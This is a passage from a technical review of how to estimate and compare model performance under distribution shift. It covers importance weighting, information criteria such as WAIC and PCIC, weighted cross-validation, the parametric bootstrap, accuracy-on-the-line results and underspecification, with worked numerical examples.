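In both cases the networks moved toward the rule whose coefficient had fallen relative to the other's. This is good evidence for the argument, because the same architecture could fit the training data perfectly with either rule, yet ended up with very different OOD accuracy. It isn't conclusive, because Wang and Murfet designed the "almost equal" sequences to raise the counting rule's coefficient, but the shift came about in a way they had not predicted. Changing the data also changes the gradients throughout training, so the coefficients may not be the only cause.

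### Simple is not the same as intended

Even if the argument is right, a low coefficient only indicates a simple solution. Whether the developer wants that solution depends on the task. In the regression experiment, the simpler solution was the one that generalized. In the bracket experiment, most networks trained on the original data learned to count, which is the wrong rule if the developer wanted nesting. The argument would then imply that counting is the simpler rule, so choosing the network with the lowest coefficient would favor the wrong rule.

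A network might detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from the lungs or, as Zech and colleagues found, partly from marks that identify the hospital. If the marks are the simpler cue, the network that relies on them could have the lower coefficient. It would do well at hospitals where the marks still correlate with the disease and badly at the rest, but its coefficient would be the same in both cases because it is estimated only from the training data.

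Models that behave identically can also have different coefficients. Muta and Imaizumi analyse a linear model that multiplies its input by two matrices in turn. In one of their examples, three settings of the matrices have the same product. They therefore give identical outputs for every input, shifted or not, but their local coefficients are 7, 10.5 and 7.

If two networks have equal held-out scores but different coefficients, that could still be a reason to check whether they learned different things, but the developer could not use it to decide which network to release. Wang and Murfet knew which of their networks had learned which rule only because they had tested them on the omitted sequences. A developer who already has labelled data of that kind can compare the networks' accuracy directly.

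## Correcting a criterion when the shift is known

The scores so far use no information about the deployment distribution. Under covariate shift, a developer who has unlabelled deployment inputs, or knows how the input distribution will differ, can correct the scores with importance weighting. This method gives a labelled example more weight if inputs like it will be more common after release.

### Why weighting works

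Let $\ell(x,y)$ be a trained model's loss on one example, and let $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ be the densities of the inputs in training and deployment. The weight of an example is the ratio $w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)$. Then

$$L_Q = \iint \ell(x,y)\,Q(x)\,P(y\mid x)\,dx\,dy = \iint \ell(x,y)\,w(x)\,P(x)\,P(y\mid x)\,dx\,dy = \mathbb{E}_P[w(x)\,\ell(x,y)].$$

The first expression assumes that the rule $P(y \mid x)$ is the same in deployment as in training. The second replaces $Q(x)$ with $w(x)P(x)$, which requires training data wherever deployment inputs fall. The result is an average over the training distribution, so a developer can estimate $L_Q$ without bias by multiplying each held-out loss by its weight and averaging.

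Suppose 80% of the held-out tissue patches have a pale stain and 20% a dark one, and a classifier misclassifies 5% of the pale patches and 20% of the dark ones. Its ordinary held-out error is 8%. At a new hospital, 30% of patches are pale and 70% dark, so each held-out pale patch gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and each dark one gets 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The weighted error is 0.8 × 0.375 × 5% + 0.2 × 3.5 × 20% = 15.5%, the correct error for the new mixture.

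If pathologists at the new hospital labelled cells differently, the true error would change but the weighted estimate would still be 15.5%. If a tenth of the new patches had a third stain, the estimate would leave out their errors because no held-out patch has that stain.

### Shimodaira's criterion

A developer can use the weights to fit a model as well as to score it. A weighted fit minimizes the average of $w(x_i)^\lambda\,\ell_i(\theta)$ over the training examples, where $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the log loss on example $i$. The exponent $\lambda$ runs from 0, which is ordinary training, to 1, which applies the full weights. (This $\lambda$ is not the learning coefficient.) *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) showed that in large samples the full weights are best if the model is wrong, and equal weights are best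 if it is right.

A simple regression shows why. Let the outcome be the input plus normal noise with variance 1. The training inputs follow $N(0,1)$, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the deployment inputs follow $N(1,1)$. One model predicts the same value for every input, and the other fits a straight line. Both assume a noise variance of 1. With 100 training examples, the usual large-sample approximations give the following expected losses.

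| Model | Expected loss without shift | After the shift, ordinary fit | After the shift, fully weighted fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (wrong) | 1.929 | 2.429 | 1.960 |
| Straight line (right) | 1.429 | 1.434 | 1.460 |

The best constant is 0 for the training inputs and 1 for the deployment inputs, so weighting helps the constant model a lot. The best line is the same for both, so weighting only adds random error. WAIC and TIC estimate the first column. After the shift, they are half a nat too low for the constant model but almost right for the line, because the noise is the same everywhere and the line still fits.

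A developer rarely knows whether a model is right, so Shimodaira derived a criterion for choosing $\lambda$. On the loss-per-example scale, and following the restatement by Kimura and Hino (2023), in *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation*, it is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\ell_i(\hat\theta_\lambda) + \frac1n\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\hat H_\lambda^{-1}\hat C_\lambda\big).$$

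Here $\hat\theta_\lambda$ is the fitted setting and $\hat H_\lambda$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. $\hat C_\lambda$ is the average of $w(x_i)^{1+\lambda}g_i g_i^\top$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on example $i$. If every weight is 1, the formula reduces to TIC. For the constant model above, the penalty is about $3/n$ with $\lambda=0$ and $8.2/n$ with $\lambda=1$, so the criterion penalizes the weighted fit more for its extra variance.

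Kimura and Hino tested the criterion on a straight line fitted to a parabola, with deployment inputs far to one side of the training inputs. The mean squared error was 160 with ordinary training, 34 with full weights, and 28 when they used the criterion to choose from a wider family of weights. They supplied the true densities, and note that the criterion does not work for complicated nonparametric models. Like TIC, it needs an invertible $\hat H_\lambda$, which rules out most neural networks.

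### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Cross-validation avoids the matrices. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, multiplied the loss on each left-out example by its weight. They applied the derivation above to one left-out example at a time to prove that the leave-one-out estimate equals, on average, the expected deployment loss after training on $n-1$ examples. The proof makes no assumption about the model, the training method or the loss function, so the result holds for neural networks and for error rates as well as log loss. If retraining takes too much compute, weighting the losses on a single held-out set works for the same reason.

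In one simulation, a straight line was fitted to 150 noisy points from a curve, with deployment inputs near the edge of the training range. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average squared error on deployment data was 0.356 when $\lambda$ was chosen by ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 when it was chosen by weighted cross-validation, compared with 0.069 for the best possible choices of $\lambda$. In a simulated classification task, the corresponding error rates were 13.2%, 10.8% and 9.0%.

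The gains on real data were smaller. Sugiyama and colleagues classified brain signals in 14 datasets from five people, with training and test data from different recording sessions. They estimated the weights by fitting normal distributions to the inputs. Compared with ordinary cross-validation, the weighted version lowered the error on three datasets, by at most 1.3 percentage points, and left it unchanged on the other eleven. The experiment tested only the choice of $\lambda$, not how closely the weighted score matched the error in the new session. Sugiyama and colleagues caution that an unbiased score can still lead to a poor choice if its variance is high.

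The method extends to changes in class frequency if the appearance of each class stays the same. The weight is then $Q(y)/P(y)$, so a developer needs to know the new class frequencies but doesn't have to estimate a density over images. For the chest X-rays studied by Zech and colleagues, moving from a hospital with a pneumonia rate of 34.2% to one with a rate of 1.2% gives weights of 0.035 for patients with pneumonia and 1.5 for the rest. But a network could identify the hospital from an X-ray almost perfectly, so the appearance of each class probably differed between hospitals too.

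### A weighted version of WAIC

Iba and Yano (2021), in *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion for Weighted Inference*, extended WAIC in a similar way. Their criterion, PCIC, starts from a weighted posterior, in which the likelihood of example $i$ has the exponent $w_i^\lambda$, with $w_i = w(x_i)$. With $\mathbb{E}_\lambda$ and $\mathrm{Var}_\lambda$ for the mean and variance over that posterior,

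$$\text{PCIC} = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\log\mathbb{E}_\lambda\big[p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\big] + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i^{1+\lambda}\,\mathrm{Var}_\lambda\big[\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\big].$$

The first term is the weighted training loss, and the second is a weighted functional variance. An example's fitting weight $w_i^\lambda$ scales its influence on the posterior, and the score multiplies the resulting optimism by $w_i$, which gives the exponent $1+\lambda$. If all weights are 1, PCIC is WAIC. With an ordinary posterior ($\lambda=0$), PCIC is the weighted average of each example's contribution to WAIC, so a developer who has computed WAIC needs only the weights to compute PCIC.

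Iba and Yano proved that the average of PCIC differs from the average deployment loss by less than order $1/n$, for both singular and regular models. Like WAIC, PCIC can be computed from one run of posterior sampling.

Two experiments compared PCIC with WAIC on noisy points from the curve $\sin(\pi x)/(\pi x)$, with noise of standard deviation 0.25. The 50 training inputs followed $N(0,1)$, and the 50 test inputs came from a narrower distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3. The first experiment fitted a straight line with 200 values of $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 2. Across these values, PCIC stayed close to the loss on the test inputs, but WAIC did not. The second experiment used a singular model with four parameters and one ReLU unit, and used each criterion to choose $\lambda$ from 0, 0.5 and 1. Choosing by PCIC gave test losses close to the lowest available, while choosing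 by WAIC gave losses further from it.

This is direct evidence that the correction works where plain WAIC fails. But the models had at most four parameters and one input, and Iba and Yano used the true density ratio.

*Posterior Covariance Information Criterion for Arbitrary Loss Functions* (Iba and Yano, 2022) replaces the log loss with any loss, including the error rate. The penalty then becomes the posterior covariance between an example's loss and its log likelihood. This covariance measures how fast the average loss on an example changes with that example's weight in the fit. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0 removes the example from the fit, so the criterion approximates leave-one-out cross-validation without refitting.

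### Simulating the outcomes instead

Xu and Tibshirani avoid density ratios by simulating the missing labels. In Xu and Tibshirani (2022), in *Estimation of prediction error with known covariate shift*, the deployment inputs are available and the procedure is a parametric bootstrap:

1. Fit a model to the training data.
2. Treat the fitted model as the truth, and use it to generate new outcomes for both the training inputs and the deployment inputs.
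3. Refit the model to the training inputs with their generated outcomes.
4. Measure the refitted model's error on the generated deployment outcomes.
5. Repeat steps 2–4 many times and average the errors.

A second version starts from a standard estimate of the error at the training inputs and uses the simulation only to estimate how much the error differs at the deployment inputs. Xu and Tibshirani compared both versions with cross-validation in simulations. The table gives the size of each method's average bias as a share of the true error. (The lasso is a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero.)

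| Model | Cross-validation | Direct bootstrap | Bootstrap of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, 10 inputs | 77% | 6% | 7% |
| Lasso regression, 10 inputs | 45% | 6% | 4% |
| Lasso regression, 50 inputs | 48% | 12% | 6% |
| Lasso classification, 10 inputs | 45% | 23% | 11% |
| Lasso classification, 50 inputs | 54% | 37% | 23% |

In the regression simulations with shift, training inputs followed $N(0,1)$ and deployment inputs followed $N(2,2)$. The density ratio has infinite variance in this case, so importance weighting would have been unreliable.

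They also predicted violent crime rates in US states from 42 demographic variables. When they split the data at random, all methods estimated the test error about equally well. When they trained on one group of states and tested on a dissimilar group, the mean squared error of these estimates was 0.561 for the bootstrap and 0.904 for cross-validation, compared with about 0.006 for both under random splits. The bootstrap did better but was still far off, possibly because the relation between demographics and crime differs between states.

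On artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the bootstrap's estimates correlated with the true error about as well as those of two methods designed for classifiers. The bootstrap gave an error rate without the calibration that the other two needed, but it required fine-tuning the network repeatedly.

### When the candidate model is too simple

The bootstrap depends on the fitted model being nearly right. In the regression example above, an ordinary fit of the constant model would generate deployment outcomes around 0, while the real ones average 1, so the simulation would miss the rise in loss. When Xu and Tibshirani combined covariate shift with a model of the wrong form, none of their estimates came close to the true error.

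Some corrected information criteria still assume that the candidate model contains the true one. Kawakubo, Sugasawa and Kubokawa (2015), in *Conditional Akaike information under covariate shift with application to small area estimation*, note that most AIC-type criteria make this assumption. It does little harm without a shift, because a model that is too simple fits the training data badly and the criterion includes that poor fit. After a shift, the misfit at the training inputs no longer indicates the misfit at the deployment inputs. For example, a straight line can follow a curve closely over the training range but be far from it outside that range.

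In Kawakubo and colleagues' simulations, the true model had five variables. A criterion that corrected the penalty for the shift but still assumed that each candidate contained the true model was badly biased for candidates with one to four variables. Kawakubo and colleagues therefore used the largest candidate, which had all seven variables, to estimate how far off each smaller model's predictions would be at the deployment inputs. This works only if the largest candidate contains the true model. Importance weighting doesn't need such a model, because it uses real outcomes from the part of the training data that resembles deployment.

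### What weighting costs

If most deployment inputs fall where training data are sparse, a few examples get most of the weight. The effective sample size measures the loss of precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_P[w(x)^2]}.$$

A weighted average over $n$ examples is about as precise as a plain average over $n_{\text{eff}}$ deployment examples if the loss does not vary systematically with the weight. When one input shifts from $N(0,1)$ to $N(m,1)$, the weight is $w(x) = \exp(mx - m^2/2)$. The average of its square is $\exp(m^2)$, so $n_{\text{eff}} = n\exp(-m^2)$. For several independent inputs, the squared shifts add, so shifting 20 inputs by 0.5 each gives $n_{\text{eff}} = n\exp(-20 \times 0.25) = n\exp(-5)$.

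| Shift | Effective sample size from 10,000 examples | Approximate standard error of an accuracy near 80% |
|---|---|---|
| One input, $m=1$ | 3,679 | 0.7 points |
| One input, $m=2$ | 183 | 3.0 points |
| One input, $m=3$ | 1 | No useful estimate |
| 20 inputs, 0.5 each | 67 | 4.9 points |

At $m=3$, half of the deployment inputs are above 3, but only about 13 of the 10,000 training inputs are. The last row is more typical of modern data. A shift of half a standard deviation is small for any one input variable, but across 20 variables it reduces the effective sample size to less than 1% of the original.

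The simulations in which weighting succeeded had only one or two inputs. By the same definition, the 150 training examples in Sugiyama and colleagues' regression were equivalent to about 10, and Iba and Yano's 50 were equivalent to about 18. Those samples were enough to distinguish candidates with very different errors, but 10 examples would give only a rough estimate of a model's accuracy.

A developer usually estimates the effective sample size from the observed weights, as $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$. This estimate can be much too high. At $m=3$, a sample of 10,000 would typically give an estimate of a few dozen when the correct value is 1, because the inputs with the largest weights are so rare that the sample contains none of them.

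Lowering $\lambda$ makes the fitted model more stable, but the criteria above still use the full weights to score it. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) proposes averaging models fitted with different values of $\lambda$, since choosing one value ignores the uncertainty about which is best. Averaging doesn't solve the scoring problem either. A developer can cap the largest weights when scoring, but *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that this reduces the variance of the estimate and generally biases it. In the example with two stains, capping the weight of dark patches at 2 and rescaling all weights to average 1 would lower the estimated error from 15.5% to 13.6%.

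### Estimating the density ratio

The calculations so far take the ratio as given, but in practice a developer has to estimate it from training inputs and unlabelled deployment inputs. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* proposes estimating the ratio directly. It argues that estimating both densities and dividing one by the other tends to perform poorly, because estimating a density is hard.

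Another direct method is to train a classifier to tell deployment inputs from training inputs. Let $s(x)$ be the classifier's probability that an input $x$ comes from deployment. If there are equal numbers of both kinds of input, Bayes' rule gives the weight $w(x) = s(x)/(1-s(x))$. A training patch with $s = 0.5$ gets a weight of 1, and one with $s = 0.9$ gets a weight of 9.

With images, the classifier often separates the old data from the new too well. De Jong and colleagues found that the features of most pathology foundation models reveal the medical centre. If a classifier recognizes every training patch as coming from the old hospitals, all the weights are close to zero and no labelled data represent the new hospital. In the Dutch case, covariate shift seems to dominate, so the first assumption of importance weighting roughly holds, but the second probably does not. Text has a similar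 problem, since a new topic, language or document format can identify the source.

Recent work reduces the difficulty in special cases. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) addresses ratios without an upper limit, like the one in the normal example. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) describes estimating the full ratio in many dimensions as often unstable, and instead chooses weights that make the validation data match a few known properties of the deployment data, such as the distance from each prediction site to the nearest measurement. A hospital could do the same with patient age and scanner type, but the estimate would miss any relevant difference that those properties do not capture.

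Cao, Imori and Ing (2025), in *High-Dimensional Importance-Weighted Information Criteria*, study linear regression with far more candidate variables than examples. An algorithm adds one variable at a time, using weights capped at a limit that depends on the sample size. It then keeps the model with the lowest value of

$$\big(1 + s\,(k+1)\,d^2\big)\,\hat\sigma_w^2,$$

where $k$ is the number of variables, $\hat\sigma_w^2$ is the weighted mean squared error on the training data and $s$ is a constant. If the weights are not too extreme, $d^2$ is $\log(p)/n$ for $p$ candidate variables. With 1,000 examples and 100,000 candidates, $d^2$ is about 0.0115, so each added variable has to reduce the weighted error by roughly 1.15% times $s$.

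Cao and colleagues proved that this rule reaches the optimal rate of convergence even if the number of relevant variables is unknown and the linear model is wrong. The result also holds for estimated weights that are accurate enough, but the estimator they cite assumes normally distributed inputs. They require $s$ to be "sufficiently large" but do not say how large. The criterion only determines when to stop adding variables and does not predict the loss after release. They also show that if the full linear model is right and the means and covariances of the inputs change only moderately, an unweighted version using ordinary least squares can reach the optimal rate, which agrees with Shimodaira's result.

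For images and text, weighting in a smaller space is more promising. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) identifies two problems with high-dimensional weights. The ratio is hard to estimate, and it varies with features that are irrelevant to the prediction. The paper proposes learning a low-dimensional representation of the inputs and estimating the ratio there. If only one of the 20 inputs in the table affected both the outcome and the model's prediction, weighting by that input alone would raise the effective sample size from 67 to 7,788.

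The representation must retain everything that helps predict the label and, when used to score an existing network, everything that network uses. If a network relies on marks that identify the hospital, its errors depend on those marks, and a representation without them would give the wrong estimate. But if the representation keeps the marks, the original problem returns, because no training image has the new hospital's marks.

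## How far held-out accuracy predicts accuracy after a shift

Importance weighting needs labelled examples that resemble the deployment inputs, and developers often have none. Many rely instead on ordinary held-out accuracy, assuming that the model with the best score will also do best after a shift. That assumption holds surprisingly well on some datasets but fails badly on others.

### A line through many models

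Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on a shifted test set against its accuracy on held-out data from its training distribution. For many pairs of datasets, the points lay close to a straight line. Most models lost accuracy after the shift, but in these cases, held-out accuracy predicted the size of the loss.

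The line is straightest on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If $a_P$ is held-out accuracy and $a_Q$ is accuracy after the shift, the line is

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_Q) = s\,\Phi^{-1}(a_P) + c.$$

Suppose one older model scored 80% before a shift and 66% after it, and another scored 90% and 78%. These two results give $s = 0.82$ and $c = -0.28$. A new model with a held-out accuracy of 95% should then score about 86% after the shift.

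The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in shifted results that the line explains. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Training data | Shifted test data | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A newly collected version of the test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A newly collected version of the test set | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
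| Wildlife photos, pretrained networks | Photos from other cameras | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos, networks trained from scratch | Photos from other cameras | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | The test set with independent noise on each pixel | 0.44 |

Finding $s$ and $c$ requires testing several models on labelled data from the shifted distribution. A developer who has such data can test the new model directly, so the line is more useful when the developer can't access the data, for instance when a hospital has published the accuracy of older models but keeps its images private. Agreement between models can sometimes replace the labels (see the next section).

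The new model also has to fall on the same line as the old ones. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned stayed on the line for satellite images but formed a separate line for wildlife photos.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why a line might appear. The inputs of two equally common classes are normally distributed around $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The shift changes $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$ and $\sigma$ to $\gamma\sigma$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction. For a linear classifier with a weight vector $\theta$ of length 1, held-out accuracy is $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$. Substituting the shifted values gives

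$$\Phi^{-1}(a_Q) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(a_P) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta.$$

In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the last term is close to zero and all classifiers lie on a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, a classifier with 95% held-out accuracy has 87.5% accuracy after the shift, and one with 90% has 81.5%.

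The argument depends on the shift being unrelated to what the models have learned. If the shift changes a shortcut that only some of them use, $\theta\cdot\Delta$ is large for those models and small for the rest, and the models' accuracies no longer fall on a line. A change in the covariance of the inputs can also weaken the linear relationship. With noise added to CIFAR-10, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93 when the noise was given the same covariance as the images.

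### Shifts without a line

The Dutch hospital data are among the exceptions. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% held-out accuracy scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a hospital outside the training set. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, and strong data augmentation only reduced it. One possible cause is that many patches from the same slide look alike, so the test set contains fewer distinct cases than its size suggests.

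Tabular data provide further exceptions. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared networks pretrained on many tables. On a home-equity credit dataset, the networks all scored between 0.70 and 0.74 before a shift in class frequencies, but their scores differed more after it. The two networks that scored best after the shift had only moderate scores before it.

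A high $R^2$ can also be an artefact. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on census records from California to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000, and tested them on other states and Puerto Rico. They trained one set of classifiers on the original records and another on text embeddings, vectors that a language model computes from a written version of each record. Many of the classifiers trained on embeddings gave the same answer for everyone. In one comparison with Puerto Rico, 62% did, and $R^2$ was higher than for the classifiers trained on the original records.

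For example, suppose four working classifiers have held-out accuracies of 78%, 78%, 82% and 82%, and accuracies after the shift of 70%, 80%, 70% and 80%. The two accuracies are unrelated, so $R^2$ is 0. Now add six classifiers that always predict the same class and all score 60% before the shift and 90% after it. $R^2$ for the ten is 0.83, but held-out accuracy still doesn't predict which of the four working classifiers will be more accurate after the shift. In Puerto Rico, most people belonged to the lower income class, so the classifiers that always predicted that class appeared to be among the most accurate there.

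Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, studied provenance shift, in which the relation between a text's source and its label changes. In their training data, the positive label was four times as common in one source as in the other. In the shifted test data, they reversed this ratio but kept the overall frequencies of labels and sources the same. Across five training runs per dataset, worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the group where the model does worst) before the shift did not predict worst-group accuracy after it.

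The strength of the shift was a much better predictor. When Tan and colleagues varied it, a linear fit to shift strength explained 86%, 94% and 97% of the variation in worst-group accuracy on three datasets. This forecast describes how one model gets worse as the shift grows, and does not rank several models. It requires labelled examples from each source and a guess at how the relation between source and label will change.

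An ordinary held-out set may contain most of the information needed to predict accuracy after a shift. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of texts that have the usual label for their source, and on 60% of the others. If 80% of texts have the usual label, its overall accuracy is 88%. If that share drops to 20% after release and accuracy within each group stays the same, overall accuracy falls to 67%. A developer would see this risk by reporting held-out accuracy for each group separately instead of only the overall 88%.

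### When a better held-out score means a worse model

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that held-out accuracy and accuracy after a shift are sometimes negatively correlated. They took ten networks trained on the Dutch hospital images and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. For almost every network, the retrained versions with higher held-out accuracy tended to do worse at the unseen hospital.

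Whether this pattern is visible depends on which models one compares. When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks after ten training passes, held-out accuracies were nearly equal, but accuracies at the new hospital differed widely. They argue that earlier studies missed negative relations because those studies compared architectures and did not follow each model through training. They also found negative relations, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets. On one of these, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird, stopping training when held-out accuracy peaked gave lower accuracy after the shift than stopping at some other point.

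Held-out accuracy can be negatively related to accuracy after a shift when a feature improves predictions before the shift but worsens them afterward. Models that rely more on that feature have higher held-out accuracy but lower accuracy after the shift.

Label errors can have a similar effect. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which they had linked the region to the label. When they also corrupted labels with probability 0.5 and trained until the networks fitted every label, held-out accuracy and accuracy after the shift became negatively correlated. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean or the networks did not fit all the noisy ones.

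Their explanation is that a model has to use irrelevant inputs to memorize wrong labels. Consider a linear classifier whose relevant input adds 1 to the score of positive examples and subtracts 1 from the score of negative ones. The classifier also gives a weight of 0.05 to each of 100 irrelevant inputs, which are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. These inputs add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, so held-out accuracy is 97.7%. If a shift lowers every irrelevant input by 0.5, all scores fall by 100 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5. The classifier then labels almost everything negative, and its accuracy on balanced classes drops to about 50%.

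More training data may not help, because at a fixed rate of label errors, a larger training set contains more wrong labels for the model to memorize. In simulations, Sanyal and colleagues found that larger noisy training sets raised held-out accuracy but lowered accuracy after the shift.

### Underspecification

In the cases above, models with different held-out scores were ranked wrongly. Held-out accuracy is also uninformative when the scores are equal. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out scores that behave differently elsewhere. They tested for this in four steps:

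1. They trained the same model many times, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the random seed.
2. They checked that the held-out scores were nearly equal.
3. They ran every version on stress tests, which are test sets that change the inputs in some relevant way.
4. They compared the spread of results with the spread on ordinary held-out data, and checked whether the held-out ranking predicted the ranking on the stress test.

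The experiments on photographs used ResNet-50, a standard network, and BiT, a larger one pretrained on about 300 million images. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of accuracy across runs.

| Test photographs | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
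| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

ResNet-50's results varied more than 20 times as much between runs on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. But its average accuracy fell by 56 points, far more than the differences between runs, so choosing a better seed would have recovered only a small part of the loss.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on one of the standard test sets. This score had a rank correlation of 0.07 with accuracy on a test designed to expose reliance on shared words. Its correlation with accuracy on sentences with spelling errors was 0.40, so the held-out score was sometimes informative.

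Linear models also have this problem. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 of them to predict eye pressure from genetic data. The models used different variants from groups of closely correlated genetic variants, and they performed about equally well on British test data. The rank correlation between their results on British and non-British people was only 0.135.

These weak correlations are compatible with the lines that Miller and colleagues found. A line fitted to models whose accuracies range from poor to excellent can have an $R^2$ near 1 and still fail to rank the best models when they differ by only a tenth of a point. Held-out accuracy is therefore more useful for discarding weak models than for choosing among the best, at least on datasets where such a line exists.

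In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) formally define the degree of underspecification as the share of all possible parameter settings that give models with low training and validation error but different predictions on shifted data. They conclude that validation on the training distribution cannot be used to select a model for a shifted distribution without further assumptions.

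### Two models with identical scores

An example that can be solved exactly shows that the other training-data scores have the same limit. An input $x_1$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target is $y = x_1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. A second input, $x_2$, equals $x_1$ in every training example but $-x_1$ after release. Model A predicts $wx_1$ and model B predicts $wx_2$. Both models use the true noise level and a standard normal prior for the weight $w$.

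Because $x_1 = x_2$ throughout training, the two models give every training label the same probability at every value of $w$. They therefore have the same posterior and make the same predictions for any held-out example from the training distribution. The table assumes 100 typical training examples and, for the results after release, a learned weight of exactly 1.

| | Model A, uses $x_1$ | Model B, uses $x_2$ |
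|---|---|---|
| WAIC | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Log marginal likelihood minus best fit | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Squared error after release | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| Log loss after release | 0.73 | 8.73 |

Model A's error after release is $\varepsilon$, so its mean squared error is 0.25. Model B predicts $-x_1$, so its error is $2x_1 + \varepsilon$ and its mean squared error is $4 + 0.25 = 4.25$.

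This proves that no score computed only from the prior and the likelihood of the training data can always identify the better model after a shift. Both models also have the same learning coefficient, 1/2. More training data or a larger held-out set from the same source would not break the tie. Importance weighting would not break it either, because no training example has $x_2 = -x_1$. If $x_1$ rather than $x_2$ had changed sign relative to the target, model B would have been the better choice with the same scores.

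The tie depends on a perfect match between the two inputs, so this example does not prove that the scores are useless under every shift. If $x_2$ equalled $x_1$ in only 95% of training examples, model B's best weight would be 0.9 and its squared error on the training distribution would be 0.44, compared with 0.25 for model A. Model A would then score better on every measure, given enough data. A developer who knows that $x_2$ is an artefact, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray, can also rule out model B in advance, but the developer has to learn this from something other than the scores.

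### Averaging over weights that training never tested

A Bayesian might prefer to use both inputs and average over the uncertainty in their weights. Model C predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with independent standard normal priors on the weights. Because $x_1 = x_2$ in the training data, the data determine only the sum $w_1 + w_2$, which is close to 1 after training. The difference $w_1 - w_2$ keeps its prior variance of 2. After release, $x_2 = -x_1$, so the prediction is $(w_1 - w_2)x_1$.

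The most probable setting is $w_1 = w_2 = 0.5$, which predicts 0 for every input after release. The posterior average also predicts 0, so both have a squared error of 1.25. But the average includes the uncertainty about $w_1 - w_2$, so its predictive variance is 2.25 rather than 0.25, and its log loss is 1.60 rather than 2.73. Averaging helps in this linear model because it makes the model less confident on inputs where the prediction depends on that difference.

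Bayesian model averaging can make a neural network less accurate after a shift. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, give the example of handwritten digits whose corner pixels are always black, with a value of 0. The weights on those pixels never affect a training prediction, so their posterior is as spread out as their prior. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes them towards 0. If the corner pixels are no longer black after deployment, they have little effect on the ordinary network's predictions, while the Bayesian network multiplies them by random weights.

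These random effects do not cancel, because the network is nonlinear. For example, a hidden unit that outputs $\max(0, wx)$ for a single pixel $x$ always outputs 0 if $w = 0$. But if $w$ still follows a standard normal prior, changing the pixel from 0 to 1 raises the unit's average output from 0 to 0.40, and later layers pass the change on to the prediction. Izmailov and colleagues show that the same happens with any combination of inputs that is constant at 0 throughout training, even if each input varies.

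Choosing a model by held-out accuracy can mean picking the one that does much worse after a shift. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, a Bayesian network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than an ordinarily trained one. On the most heavily pixelated images, the Bayesian network scored 44% and the ordinary one 69%. WAIC could not have revealed this risk either, because its penalty is unaffected by weights that don't change predictions on the training data.

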